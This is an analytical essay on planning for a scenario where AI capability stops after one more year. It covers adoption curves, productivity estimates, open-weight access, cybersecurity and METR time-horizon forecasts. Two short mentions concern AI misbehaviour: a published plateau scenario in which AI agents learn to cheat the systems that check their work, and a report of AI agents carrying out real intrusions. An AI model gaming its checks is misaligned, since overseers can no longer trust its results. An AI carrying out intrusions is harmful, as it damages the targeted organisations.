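| Public releases | Models inside the laboratories, and any research they speed up |
| Larger training runs | Models trained with the same compute and better methods |
| Training of more capable models | Cheaper models of equal capability, tools, adoption, number of copies |
| All training | Tools, adoption, number of copies |

If laboratories halted public releases but continued to advance, outsiders could mistake this for a stop. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods account for a little over half of the rise in capability, so if only the size of training runs were limited, an index that now gains 14 points a year might still gain seven or eight. The gain could be smaller, because researchers also need growing amounts of compute to find those methods. The stop assumption, which corresponds to the third row, is stricter than a limit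 on size, but it still allows developers to train a small model that matches last year's large one.

Even under the strictest version, existing models would become more useful, because programmers could connect them to more software and firms could learn which jobs to give them. Companies would also run more copies of them, since a copy needs no new training. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of how firms combine people and AI, contrasts human expertise, which is scarce and therefore earns high wages, with AI capability, which anyone with enough compute can copy.

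However, more copies are not a substitute for better models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in efficiency, which get more AI labour out of the same chips, from improvements in capability, which widen the range of tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that AI can't do make up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually limit how fast it can go. If AI can do 60% of a project, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole project only 2.5 times as fast, because people still have to do the other 40%.

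### Describing the last models

On the chosen date, the best models would score about 183 on the index if the time horizon went back to doubling every seven months, and about 203 if Anthropic's recent pace continued. Assuming the time horizon is roughly 64 hours today and doubles with every five points, the lower score corresponds to about 220 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work, and the higher one to about 3,600 hours, or almost two years.

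Many conclusions depend only on the low end of the 16-fold range. If a consequence follows from models that can complete half of all month-long software tasks, it usually also follows from better models. The planner can therefore reason from the lower figure and allow for the gap between tests and ordinary work. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI persists, 220 hours on tidy test problems would correspond to just under seven hours on OpenAI's own research tasks.

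The description should also include a budget. Models often do better when they can use more computing power on a task, so the same model could have a longer horizon in 2030 just because computing had become cheaper. A planner who leaves out the budget may see capability keep rising after the assumed stop.

### Deriving the consequences

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* shows why consequences can keep growing after capability stops. This 2026 economic stress test treats the range of tasks that AI can do separately from the share of those tasks that firms have actually automated. Firms lag behind because they have to check the output, settle who is liable for mistakes and fit AI into their existing systems. The share of all tasks that firms have automated is then

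automated share = s × d(t)

d(t) = D / ( 1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)) )

Here s is the share of all tasks that AI could do, and d(t) is the fraction of those that firms have automated by time t. The fraction follows an S-curve with a ceiling D, a speed κ and a midpoint t₀. After AI progress stops, s stays constant while d(t) keeps rising.

Suppose AI could do 30% of all tasks in December 2027 and didn't improve after that, and firms had automated a tenth of those tasks, or 3% of the total. If the ceiling is 100% and κ is 0.69, the odds that a firm has automated a suitable task double every year. They start at 1 to 9 and reach 8 to 9 after three years, so d(t) rises from 10% to 47%. Firms would then have automated 14% of all tasks, almost five times as many as in December 2027.

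The speed of adoption varies widely between industries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years. Medical systems that diagnose as accurately as people in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before doctors widely use them. The report adds that experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink once companies see clear benefits or whether organisations and regulators always need years to adapt. This disagreement matters even more if AI progress stops after a year, because adoption would then be the main thing still changing.

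### Lifting the assumption

If the planner assumes that progress will continue, conclusions that depend on what models can do mostly still hold, because later models can usually do the same things, but any conclusion that depends on a model's limitations may fail as soon as a better model arrives.

*Organizing Intelligence* offers an example of the second kind. It attributes the small economic effect of recent AI progress partly to models' poor coordination, which keeps up demand for experienced managers who can direct complicated work across teams. A company could safely train managers for the next 20 years if progress stopped while models still coordinated badly, but that plan might fail if progress continued. Claude Fable 5.2's work with more than 1,000 subagents suggests that models' weakness in coordination may not last.

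An extra year of progress also changes some conclusions about what models can do. A hospital might spend three years building software to work around the flaws of the 2027 models, which would be sensible if those were the last ones. If the 2028 models lacked the flaws, much of that work would be wasted, although hospitals would still use AI. Planners therefore have to test each decision separately, even when the general prediction behind it looks safe.

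### Setting progress to zero and learning that it stopped

The phrase "if progress stops" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The planner can set progress to zero and leave everything else as it was, which statisticians call intervening. Or the planner can imagine learning in 2028 that progress has stopped, which they call conditioning. That news would also be evidence about why progress stopped, and the cause could affect much more than the models.

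The adoption example shows how much this matters. Setting progress to zero leaves investment, prices and public attitudes alone, so adoption rises from 10% to 47% in three years, as before. To forecast adoption after learning of a stop, the planner needs to know what might have caused it:

adoption given a stop = sum over causes of (chance of the cause given a stop × adoption given that cause)

Suppose that during the next year there is a 3% chance that AI hits a technical limit, a 4% chance that an investment crash ends the training of better models, and a 3% chance that governments and companies agree to a lasting pause. If no two of these can happen together, the total chance of a stop is 10%. Dividing each cause's chance by 10% gives the chance that it was the cause, given that a stop happened. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

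| Cause of the stop | Chance given a stop | Yearly growth in the odds of adoption | Adoption after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | 30% | 2 times | 47% |
| Investment crash | 40% | 1.25 times | 18% |
| Agreed pause | 30% | 1.5 times | 27% |
| Weighted average | | | 29% |

If progress stops because of a technical limit, customers need not be affected, so adoption continues at its old speed. If it stops because of a crash, some AI suppliers would close or raise their prices, and their customers would have less to spend. A pause agreed by governments might cover only training, but it would probably follow a serious accident, which would also make customers and regulators more cautious. Because some causes of a stop would also slow adoption, learning that progress has stopped gives a forecast of 29%, compared with 47% from simply setting progress to zero.

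A technical limit could also speed up adoption. Some firms postpone buying AI because they expect a better model in six months, and proof of a limit would remove that reason to wait. If the odds of adoption then grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, adoption after a technical limit would reach 63%. With the same probabilities, the average across the three causes would rise to 34%. If a technical limit had a probability of 80% and the other two causes 10% each, the average would be 55%, higher than the figure for setting progress to zero.

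If progress stops after one more year, the last models will probably also be weaker than the trend implies. A technical limit that halted progress in December would probably slow it for months beforehand, and a crash in the spring would cancel some of the training planned for the autumn.

Setting progress to zero is better for estimating what existing models would do by themselves. An investor deciding what to buy after hearing that progress has stopped needs a forecast that also includes how people would react to the stop. It is a mistake to switch between the two in one argument, for example by claiming that adoption would continue unchanged after a stop and then using that claim to predict what would follow a crash.

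### Plateaus in published scenarios

Several organisations have published sets of scenarios that include a plateau. The most detailed set is in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy. In their four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the first, capabilities barely change after 2025, while companies continue to adopt AI and build applications for it. The paper compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots.

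The OECD scenario lists possible causes of a stop in progress, including technical limits, a fall in investment, public caution and government policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a technical limit could coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance, while public caution could hold back both development and adoption. Because the scenario covers all these cases, it can't be specific about how quickly adoption would continue.

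Hobbs and colleagues set their plateau too low. Using information available up to October 2025, they assumed that AI would level off at twice the task lengths it could handle then, which meant four hours for software and three minutes for using a computer. When the paper came out in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a software horizon of about 12 hours. The paper also mentions the possibility of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, which is almost exactly the one-more-year assumption and would have been more accurate.

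The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts the OECD's scenarios and calls all four plausible. Neither publication assigns them probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the evidence is too uncertain, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. Those experts mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the slowing or continuing scenario, though some also considered a stall plausible. The paper argues that some new methods will probably appear by 2030 and that further scaling should bring at least small gains. These are reasons to think a complete stall is less likely than a slowdown, but the paper does not estimate how much less likely.

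*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reason for avoiding precise probabilities. This review for RAND, an American policy research organisation, notes that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. It recommends the same approach to AI, with attention to scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. The review mentions that a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause a long stagnation, but doesn't develop this scenario. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues think stagnation would make forecasts of human-level AI less important, and research on innovation and the spread of technology more important.

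A planner who only wants to assume zero progress doesn't need probabilities. But forecasting what would happen after a real stop requires knowing at least how likely its possible causes are relative to each other, as the adoption example shows. The OECD and RAND publications don't provide this information. Sarma and colleagues come close by asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how progress would change under different levels of investment.

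Other scenario sets avoid the problem by specifying why progress slows. In the plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a shortage of data limits progress, AI agents learn to cheat the systems that check their work, and American investment stalls. By 2027 attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that people can run locally. That shift plausibly follows from those causes, but it need not follow from a pause that left investment high. The "Slow Burn" scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines slower progress with less disruption. Mollick expects ten years of disruption even without any further progress, so a slowdown would not necessarily bring low disruption.

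### Objections and replies

Readers may mistake the assumption for a forecast, because a number calculated from fixed capabilities looks the same as any other economic prediction once someone quotes it without its conditions. Erdil's criticism of Acemoglu's ten-year estimate concerns this problem. Authors can reduce the risk by stating how likely they think a stop is, as Mollick does when he calls it the least likely scenario. Sytsma similarly says that Tool World and Agent World are extremes, not predictions. But people can easily leave out such warnings when they quote a conclusion, so it is safer to state with each conclusion how continued progress would affect it.

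A more serious objection is that assuming a stop excludes some dangers. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, which would matter largely because of the progress it made possible afterwards, and the assumption rules out that progress by definition. Supporters can reply that the method is meant to find actions worth taking whether or not progress stops, and that planners can consider the other risks once they lift the assumption. This reply works only if planners do lift it. A government that never did could prepare well for the spread of existing AI and still have no plan for AI systems that build their successors.

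Sarma and colleagues suggest starting from the fastest plausible progress rather than from a stop, because preparing for demanding scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones. That is a good argument for preparations that take little money or effort, such as deciding in advance who would respond to an emergency. It is weaker for expensive or unpopular measures, because people who doubt the demanding scenario won't support them. Assuming a stop can win their support for at least part of the work, since it doesn't require believing in rapid progress.

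The assumption could also make people complacent. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against relying on futures that seem comfortable and probable, and a world in which AI stops improving may sound like one. But the assumption includes another year of gains followed by years of adoption, so it doesn't justify doing nothing. It may even make people who dismiss AI because they expect the boom to end less complacent, since they would have to explain why they can ignore the models that already exist.

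Complacency is more likely when planners renew the assumption every year. In February 2025, a planner who assumed one more year of progress at the seven-month doubling rate and then a stop would have prepared for a time horizon of a little over three hours. A year later the horizon was about 12 hours. The planner could repeat the exercise with the new figure, but would again be preparing only for the next year's models. Planning one year ahead is good enough for decisions that take a few months to carry out. But a new training programme or a change in the law can take several years, and planners who wait for each year's models before starting the next programme or law will keep finishing too late.

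## What would still change if progress stopped

If nobody trained a more capable model after 1 December 2027, firms would still need years to learn how to use the existing ones, and cheaper versions would reach more people, including attackers. Economists have estimated some of these effects, but mostly from models released in 2025 or earlier, so their estimates probably understate what the models of late 2027 could do.

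### Calculating the effect on output

Economists usually treat the economy as a collection of tasks. They estimate how much of the work AI affects, how much it saves on that work, and how far firms have adopted it:

productivity gain = share of work affected × cost saving × adoption rate

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving in one part of the economy raises total output by the saving multiplied by that part's share. For example, a 10% saving on work that makes up 2% of the economy raises total output by 0.2%.

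A fuller example uses figures from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that projects the economic effects of policy. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon estimates that 40% of US labour income comes from work exposed to AI. He assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that work, so AI affects 9.2% of the economy (40% × 23%). He puts the saving in labour costs at about 25%, which reduces the total cost of these tasks by 15% if labour accounts for 60% of it. Productivity is then 1.4% higher (9.2% × 15%) once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it, and 0.7% higher at half that level of adoption.

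This is a gain in total factor productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, usually rises more because firms also invest in new equipment.

### Why the estimates differ

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the same formula to get the ten-year gain of about 0.7% that Erdil criticised. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the formula and got a very different result.

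The highest of the three estimates compared here comes from Anthropic. The company had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations from autumn 2025 and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. Claude estimated that the average task would take a person 1.4 hours and that AI cuts that time by 80%. Anthropic assumed that AI saves no time on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations, that its models don't improve, and that the whole economy adopts them within ten years. On these assumptions, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, and total factor productivity about 1.1 points faster.

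The table compares the gains after full adoption. The middle column uses the worked example above, and the 11% share in the last column is a rough figure calculated backward from Anthropic's result.

| | Acemoglu | Arnon, starting inputs | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 9.2% | about 11% |
| Gain on that work | 15% | 15% | about 97% |
| Total factor productivity | +0.7% | +1.4% | +11% |

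Acemoglu and Arnon start from the same classification of tasks but differ over the share of work affected. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do at least 90% of it. Arnon lowers the threshold to 50% and gives more weight to tasks AI could do almost entirely. Arnon's choices double the exposed share of the economy from 20% to 40%.

Anthropic's estimate is higher mainly because it uses a larger saving on each task. Some of the difference comes from how Anthropic counts that saving. It treats a task that takes a fifth of the time as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61, which becomes 0.97 after multiplying by a labour share of 60%. If Anthropic had counted the 80% reduction in time as a simple cost saving, as the other two do, its result would be about 5% instead of 11%.

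Neither figure for the saving is likely to be right for 2027. Arnon's 25% is roughly the average of seven studies, some of which tested ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, models far weaker than today's. Anthropic's 80% leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's estimates of how long the work would take were only slightly less accurate than developers' own, but the test didn't measure how much time AI saved.

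*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic's economists, suggests that the time AI saves depends on the user as well as the model. It found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff. These are self-reports, and the two groups do different work, but if practice explains even part of the difference, other users could save more time without any new model.

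In January 2026, Anthropic revised its estimate to allow for failures. Multiplying each saving by Claude's success rate on that kind of task reduced the yearly gain from 1.8 points to 1.2, or to 1.0 using data from customers who connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic then assumed that the tasks within a job can't easily replace one another. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them, so the slow tasks limit the gain. This reduced the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. Over ten years, that would raise total factor productivity by roughly 4% to 5%, which is about three times the figure in the worked example, down from eight times under the original estimate.

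### Adding another year of capability

Anthropic's estimates depend on the models people were using in autumn 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the Penn Wharton projection allows for improvement. Arnon expects the saving in labour costs to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and the affected share of the economy from just under 10% to about 15%. With the same 60% labour share, this gives a gain of 3.6%, close to his published projection of 3.7% by 2075. More than half of the projected gain therefore comes from assumed changes in AI and the economy, not from the spread of existing tools.

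A better model could raise Anthropic's estimate by failing less often. The reduction from 1.8 points to 1.2 implies a success rate of about two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. METR's formula gives a rough idea of how a year's progress would change those odds. If the time horizon grows eightfold and β is 1, the odds also grow eightfold, and the success rate rises to 94%. But among customers who connect Claude to their own software, the success rate drops only from around 60% on tasks under an hour to 45% on tasks over five hours. This slow decline suggests a β nearer 0.25, which would raise the success rate to only 77%.

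AI could also take on more kinds of work. Anthropic reported that AI had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in its earlier data. The next table shows what would happen if the share of work covered also grew by a third.

| Change from the models of autumn 2025 | Points added to yearly labour productivity growth |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Success rate rises to 77% | 1.4 |
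| Success rate rises to 94% | 1.7 |
| Success rate rises to 94%, and AI covers a third more work | 2.3 |

One such year has already passed since those conversations, and another would pass in the scenario where progress stops. However, as with OpenAI's internal figures, users may give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate.

Larger changes in capability have larger effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030 (summarised in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI if AI does 4% of the economy's tasks, 8.3% higher if it does 12%, and 32% higher if it does nearly a third. From the first path to the last, the share of tasks grows about eightfold and the gain in output twentyfold, because the paper also assumes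 that AI becomes more productive at each task.

Even the middle path needs much better models than today's. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, it assumes that AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, although businesses use it for far fewer tasks. The most extreme path also assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, which could not happen if progress stopped.

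Some economists expect modest growth even if AI progress continues. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the three scenarios, argues in a separate paper that the parts of the economy AI can't improve will hold back the rest. According to Conversable Economist, he points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet long-run US growth stayed near 2% a year. In one of his illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%.

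In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider yearly economic growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. If they and Jones are right, a stop in AI progress in 2027 would affect output over the following decade less than the capability forecasts suggest, because firms couldn't have turned much of the lost capability into output within that decade.

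### How long adoption takes

The speed of adoption determines when the gains arrive. If full adoption would raise labour productivity by 12%, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth if spread over 10 years, or 0.6 points if spread over 20.

Arnon found that personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing were each used by 40% to 50% of workers ten years after the first mass-market product. Adoption then continued much more slowly. Generative AI has started somewhat faster. About 26% of US workers used it at work in the second half of 2024, roughly two years after ChatGPT's release. If progress stopped five years after that release, as assumed here, many workplaces would still be taking up the technology.

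User counts overstate how much AI is used, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as a programmer who delegates most of the job. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper largely completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find only a small effect on productivity so far and think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has older causes. The International Monetary Fund, however, suggests that the rise may be partly due to early adoption of AI, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026).

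The IMF also estimates that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to US growth in 2025. That growth came from spending on the technology, including data centres, rather than from using AI at work. If progress stopped, companies might build fewer data centres, so growth could fall at first even as they got more from existing models. The task-based formula doesn't include this possible fall in investment.

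Software that people can adopt by themselves may spread faster than earlier technologies. An employee can open a chatbot without waiting for the employer to buy a machine or install a network. By late 2024, about a third of US adults already used generative AI outside work. Users also get better with practice. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced Claude users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. Some of this difference may be because people who got poor results stopped using Claude, but the rest is improvement that doesn't depend on a new model.

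This is a good reason to expect the number of users to grow quickly. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because the most valuable uses of AI often require a firm to reorganise. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of its business customers and found that these uses almost always involved new processes, roles or reporting lines. Firms that only handed out licences mostly got modest gains from narrow tasks. The sample wasn't representative, and all the companies were already paying for Claude.

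Even Anthropic hasn't removed these bottlenecks. AI agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive AI sessions that went to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A better model might need less supervision, but a company could also reduce the waiting by changing who has to approve what. In WYSO's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts that AI will get very good but enter the economy more slowly than people think.

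Hiring may change sooner than output. About two-thirds of the companies interviewed had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, although only two reported that someone had lost a job because AI eliminated the role. Employers are already making these choices with today's models, so they would have little reason to reverse them if progress stopped.

### Who would have access

If progress stopped at the leading companies, other developers could still catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months. If the capability index is rising by 15 points a year, four months equals five points, or about one doubling of the time horizon. If open-weight models kept improving at that pace, they would match the last frontier models by about April 2028.

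The lag could be longer in practice, because laboratories may have better models that they haven't released. Developers of open models also learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' outputs, which would be harder if the leaders kept their last models private. But the leaders' models would no longer be improving, so the followers would still catch up, only later, unless the halt also covered open-weight developers.

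A company that offers a model through its own servers can refuse dangerous requests or suspend access, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Leading companies' control over who uses a given level of capability therefore tends to last only until a downloadable model reaches that level.

The price of a fixed level of capability also keeps falling, as developers train smaller models of equal capability and find ways to run them with less computing power. Suppose a task costs $100 in computing in December 2027, a person would do it for $30, and the computing cost falls by two-thirds each year. The computing would cost $33 after one year and $11 after two, so AI would become cheaper than the person during the second year with no change in its abilities.

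Cheaper computing could therefore raise the share of exposed work that firms automate above the 23% that Arnon and Acemoglu expect. If the share doubled to 46%, the gain in the worked example would also double, from 1.4% to 2.8%. But cheaper models don't reduce the cost of checking the output or fitting AI into old software, which may be the main costs for many firms. Computing prices could also fall more slowly than before if hardware became scarce. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips.

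### What this would mean for cyberattacks

Even if AI capability stopped improving, wider access to it could still change cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found that successive models complete longer hacking tasks without human help. Models already carry out real intrusions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The leading companies restrict access to their models' strongest cyber abilities, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2. But if open-weight models caught up within months of a stop, attackers could then get the same abilities despite these restrictions.

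Lower prices would also let attackers try more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If the price per attempt falls by two-thirds, the same budget pays for 60 attempts and the chance rises to 95%. This calculation overstates the effect, because attempts by the same model are not independent. METR found that models fail every time on some tasks, and more attempts at those tasks would not help.

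Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find weaknesses in their own software, and a stop in progress could help defenders more. A fixed model can find only some of the flaws in a program. Once defenders have found and repaired those, attackers with the same model have to look elsewhere, whereas continued progress would keep exposing flaws that earlier models had missed. The advantage depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs. A large software company may do so in days, while a hospital with old equipment may take years. Programmers will also keep adding flaws as they write new code. Attacks could therefore become more common for some time after a stop, mostly against organisations that are slow to update, even if the best-defended ones become safer.

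### Which consequences depend on further progress

A consequence can grow without better models if people already produce it on a small scale and adoption, lower prices or wider access can spread it. Other consequences require models to pass a particular capability threshold. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports that Alex Imas and his co-authors distinguish two such thresholds, competence at individual tasks and coordination within firms. Today's models have passed the first for many short tasks. Models might be able to coordinate the work of a whole firm within a year, but the evidence for that is much weaker than for their handling longer software tasks.

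| Consequence | Progress needed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher output from short tasks that people check | None beyond today's models | How quickly firms reorganise |
| Less hiring for work that AI partly does | None beyond today's models | Whether higher output creates other jobs |
| Downloadable models as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 | None beyond today's frontier | Whether developers keep releasing their models |
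| More cyberattacks, and more flaws found by defenders | None beyond today's models | How quickly organisations install repairs |
| Delegating month-long software projects, with about even odds of success | One more year | The gap between test problems and ordinary work |
| AI systems that coordinate work across a firm | Possibly one more year | Whether skill at single tasks carries over |
| AI doing most knowledge work | Several more years, or much faster progress | Reliability, and how far firms trust it |
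| Economic growth above 10% a year | Continued progress | Bottlenecks that AI can't remove |
| AI research that keeps accelerating itself | Continued progress | Whether new ideas become too hard to find |

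## Whether the data can tell the possible curves apart

Most of AI's larger consequences depend on whether progress after 2027 is steady, slower or faster, and past measurements don't show which it will be. Researchers have fitted all three kinds of curve to METR's time horizons about equally well. Another year of measurements won't help much, because the curves will still be close together and each measurement is imprecise.

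### Three curves from the same starting point

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon is now doubling three times a year. On a steady trend it keeps doing so. On an accelerating trend, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On a slowing trend, the growth rate halves every year, so that

doublings after t years = 3 × (1 − 2^(−t)) / ln 2

The slowing horizon doubles 2.2 times in the first year and can never grow more than about 20-fold.

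| Trend | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 4.5 times (72 hours) | 9.5 times (150 hours) | 14 times (220 hours) |
| Steady | 8 times (128 hours) | 64 times (1,020 hours) | 512 times (8,200 hours) |
| Accelerating | 10 times (167 hours) | 415 times (6,600 hours) | 3.8 million times (61 million hours) |

After one year, the highest forecast is little more than twice the lowest. After three years, the forecasts range from less than six weeks of one person's full-time work to about 30,000 years.

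METR can't measure such long horizons precisely enough to distinguish the three one-year forecasts. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. An interval with the same relative width around 128 hours would run from roughly 57 to 700 hours and include all three forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster thinks steady and slowing growth are equally likely, and next year's measurement falls exactly on the slowing curve. With errors of this size, the probability of slowing growth rises only from 50% to about 60%. A measurement on the slowing curve after two years would raise it to about 99%, provided METR could still measure as precisely. The data might separate the curves slightly better than this, because METR finds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than each model's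 own interval. But the starting value is also uncertain, which makes the curves harder to tell apart.

### Four trajectories that fit the same data

A forum reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how little the existing data narrow the choice of curve. It uses an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and question difficulty together. The capability index uses the same formula, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of METR's individual tasks.

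A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

The author tried four curves for how ability might rise with a model's release date. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic to accelerating growth. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. All four were about equally good at predicting results that the author had left out of the fit. The table shows when each curve reaches two milestones at 50% success, with 95% intervals. Some forecasters use the 125-year milestone as a sign that AI could automate coding.

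| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

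The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for the first milestone and more than two and a half years apart for the second. The intervals should be wider, because the author treated the human completion times as exact.

The data did rule out some possibilities. The fit gave no support for a power law that bends towards slower growth. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

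Later measurements haven't settled which curve is right. The newest model in the reanalysis was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts its horizon at half that of Claude Opus 4.6, or about six hours. At the straight-line fit's doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would reach about 11 hours by April 2026. METR's estimate for that month's Claude Mythos Preview was higher, at roughly 17 hours, but its interval started at 8.5 hours, so steady growth remained possible.

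Which curve fits better can also depend on the measure of capability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. On METR's 50% horizon the two nearly tie, with weights of 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. The paper also measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, and on that measure the hyperbola gets a weight of 0.99.

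That result depends heavily on the human testers. METR's fitted curve implies that the testers succeed at only 22% of 16-hour tasks, and their pay gave them a reason to abandon difficult ones. The author also found that the weights were sensitive to which models were in the fit. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI progress itself is accelerating.

### Dating a turning point

Epidemiologists have the same problem when predicting the peak of an epidemic. Castro and colleagues, in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020), fitted a model to data on Covid-19 in Spain. Even when the growth in new infections had begun to slow, they could not determine exactly when the peak would come. Their forecasts were reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths spread apart quickly.

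The formula for an S-curve shows why a turning point is so hard to date in advance. If H is the current horizon, L its ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then

current growth rate = r × (1 − H/L)

When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start. A doubling time that started at 4.3 months would have lengthened to 4.8 months. The reanalysis puts the doubling time between 3.7 and 5.1 months, so a forecaster could not detect the slowdown. Yet the inflection point, where the horizon reaches half its ceiling, would be only about 14 months away.

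A slowdown could therefore begin soon after the end of a one-year forecast without leaving a clear sign in today's data. A steady trend is good evidence about the next few months, but it hardly reduces the chance of a ceiling ten or twenty times higher than the current horizon.

### Choosing a success rate

The same reanalysis challenges METR's 80% horizons. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks of ordinary difficulty, 98% of easier ones and 20% of harder ones. If each kind makes up a third of the tasks, the model's average success rate is 66%, so its 80% horizon must be shorter than an hour. Averaging over difficulty in this way, the reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of about five minutes for one leading model of late 2025, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes.

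METR researchers replied that their method already averages over difficulty, because it fits each curve to all the attempts at tasks of every length. The author accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but not that METR's figures were right. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in guessed human completion times as differences in difficulty. Estimates of the same quantity from similar data differ more than tenfold. The disagreement has less effect on forecast dates, because the stricter definition delays the date when AI reaches 80% success on month-long tasks by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

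The success rate can also determine how fast progress appears to be. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks. Between March and the autumn of 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

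METR's formula, odds = (h/t)^β, can give rough horizons from each pair of success rates if every task is assumed to fall at the middle of its band.

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

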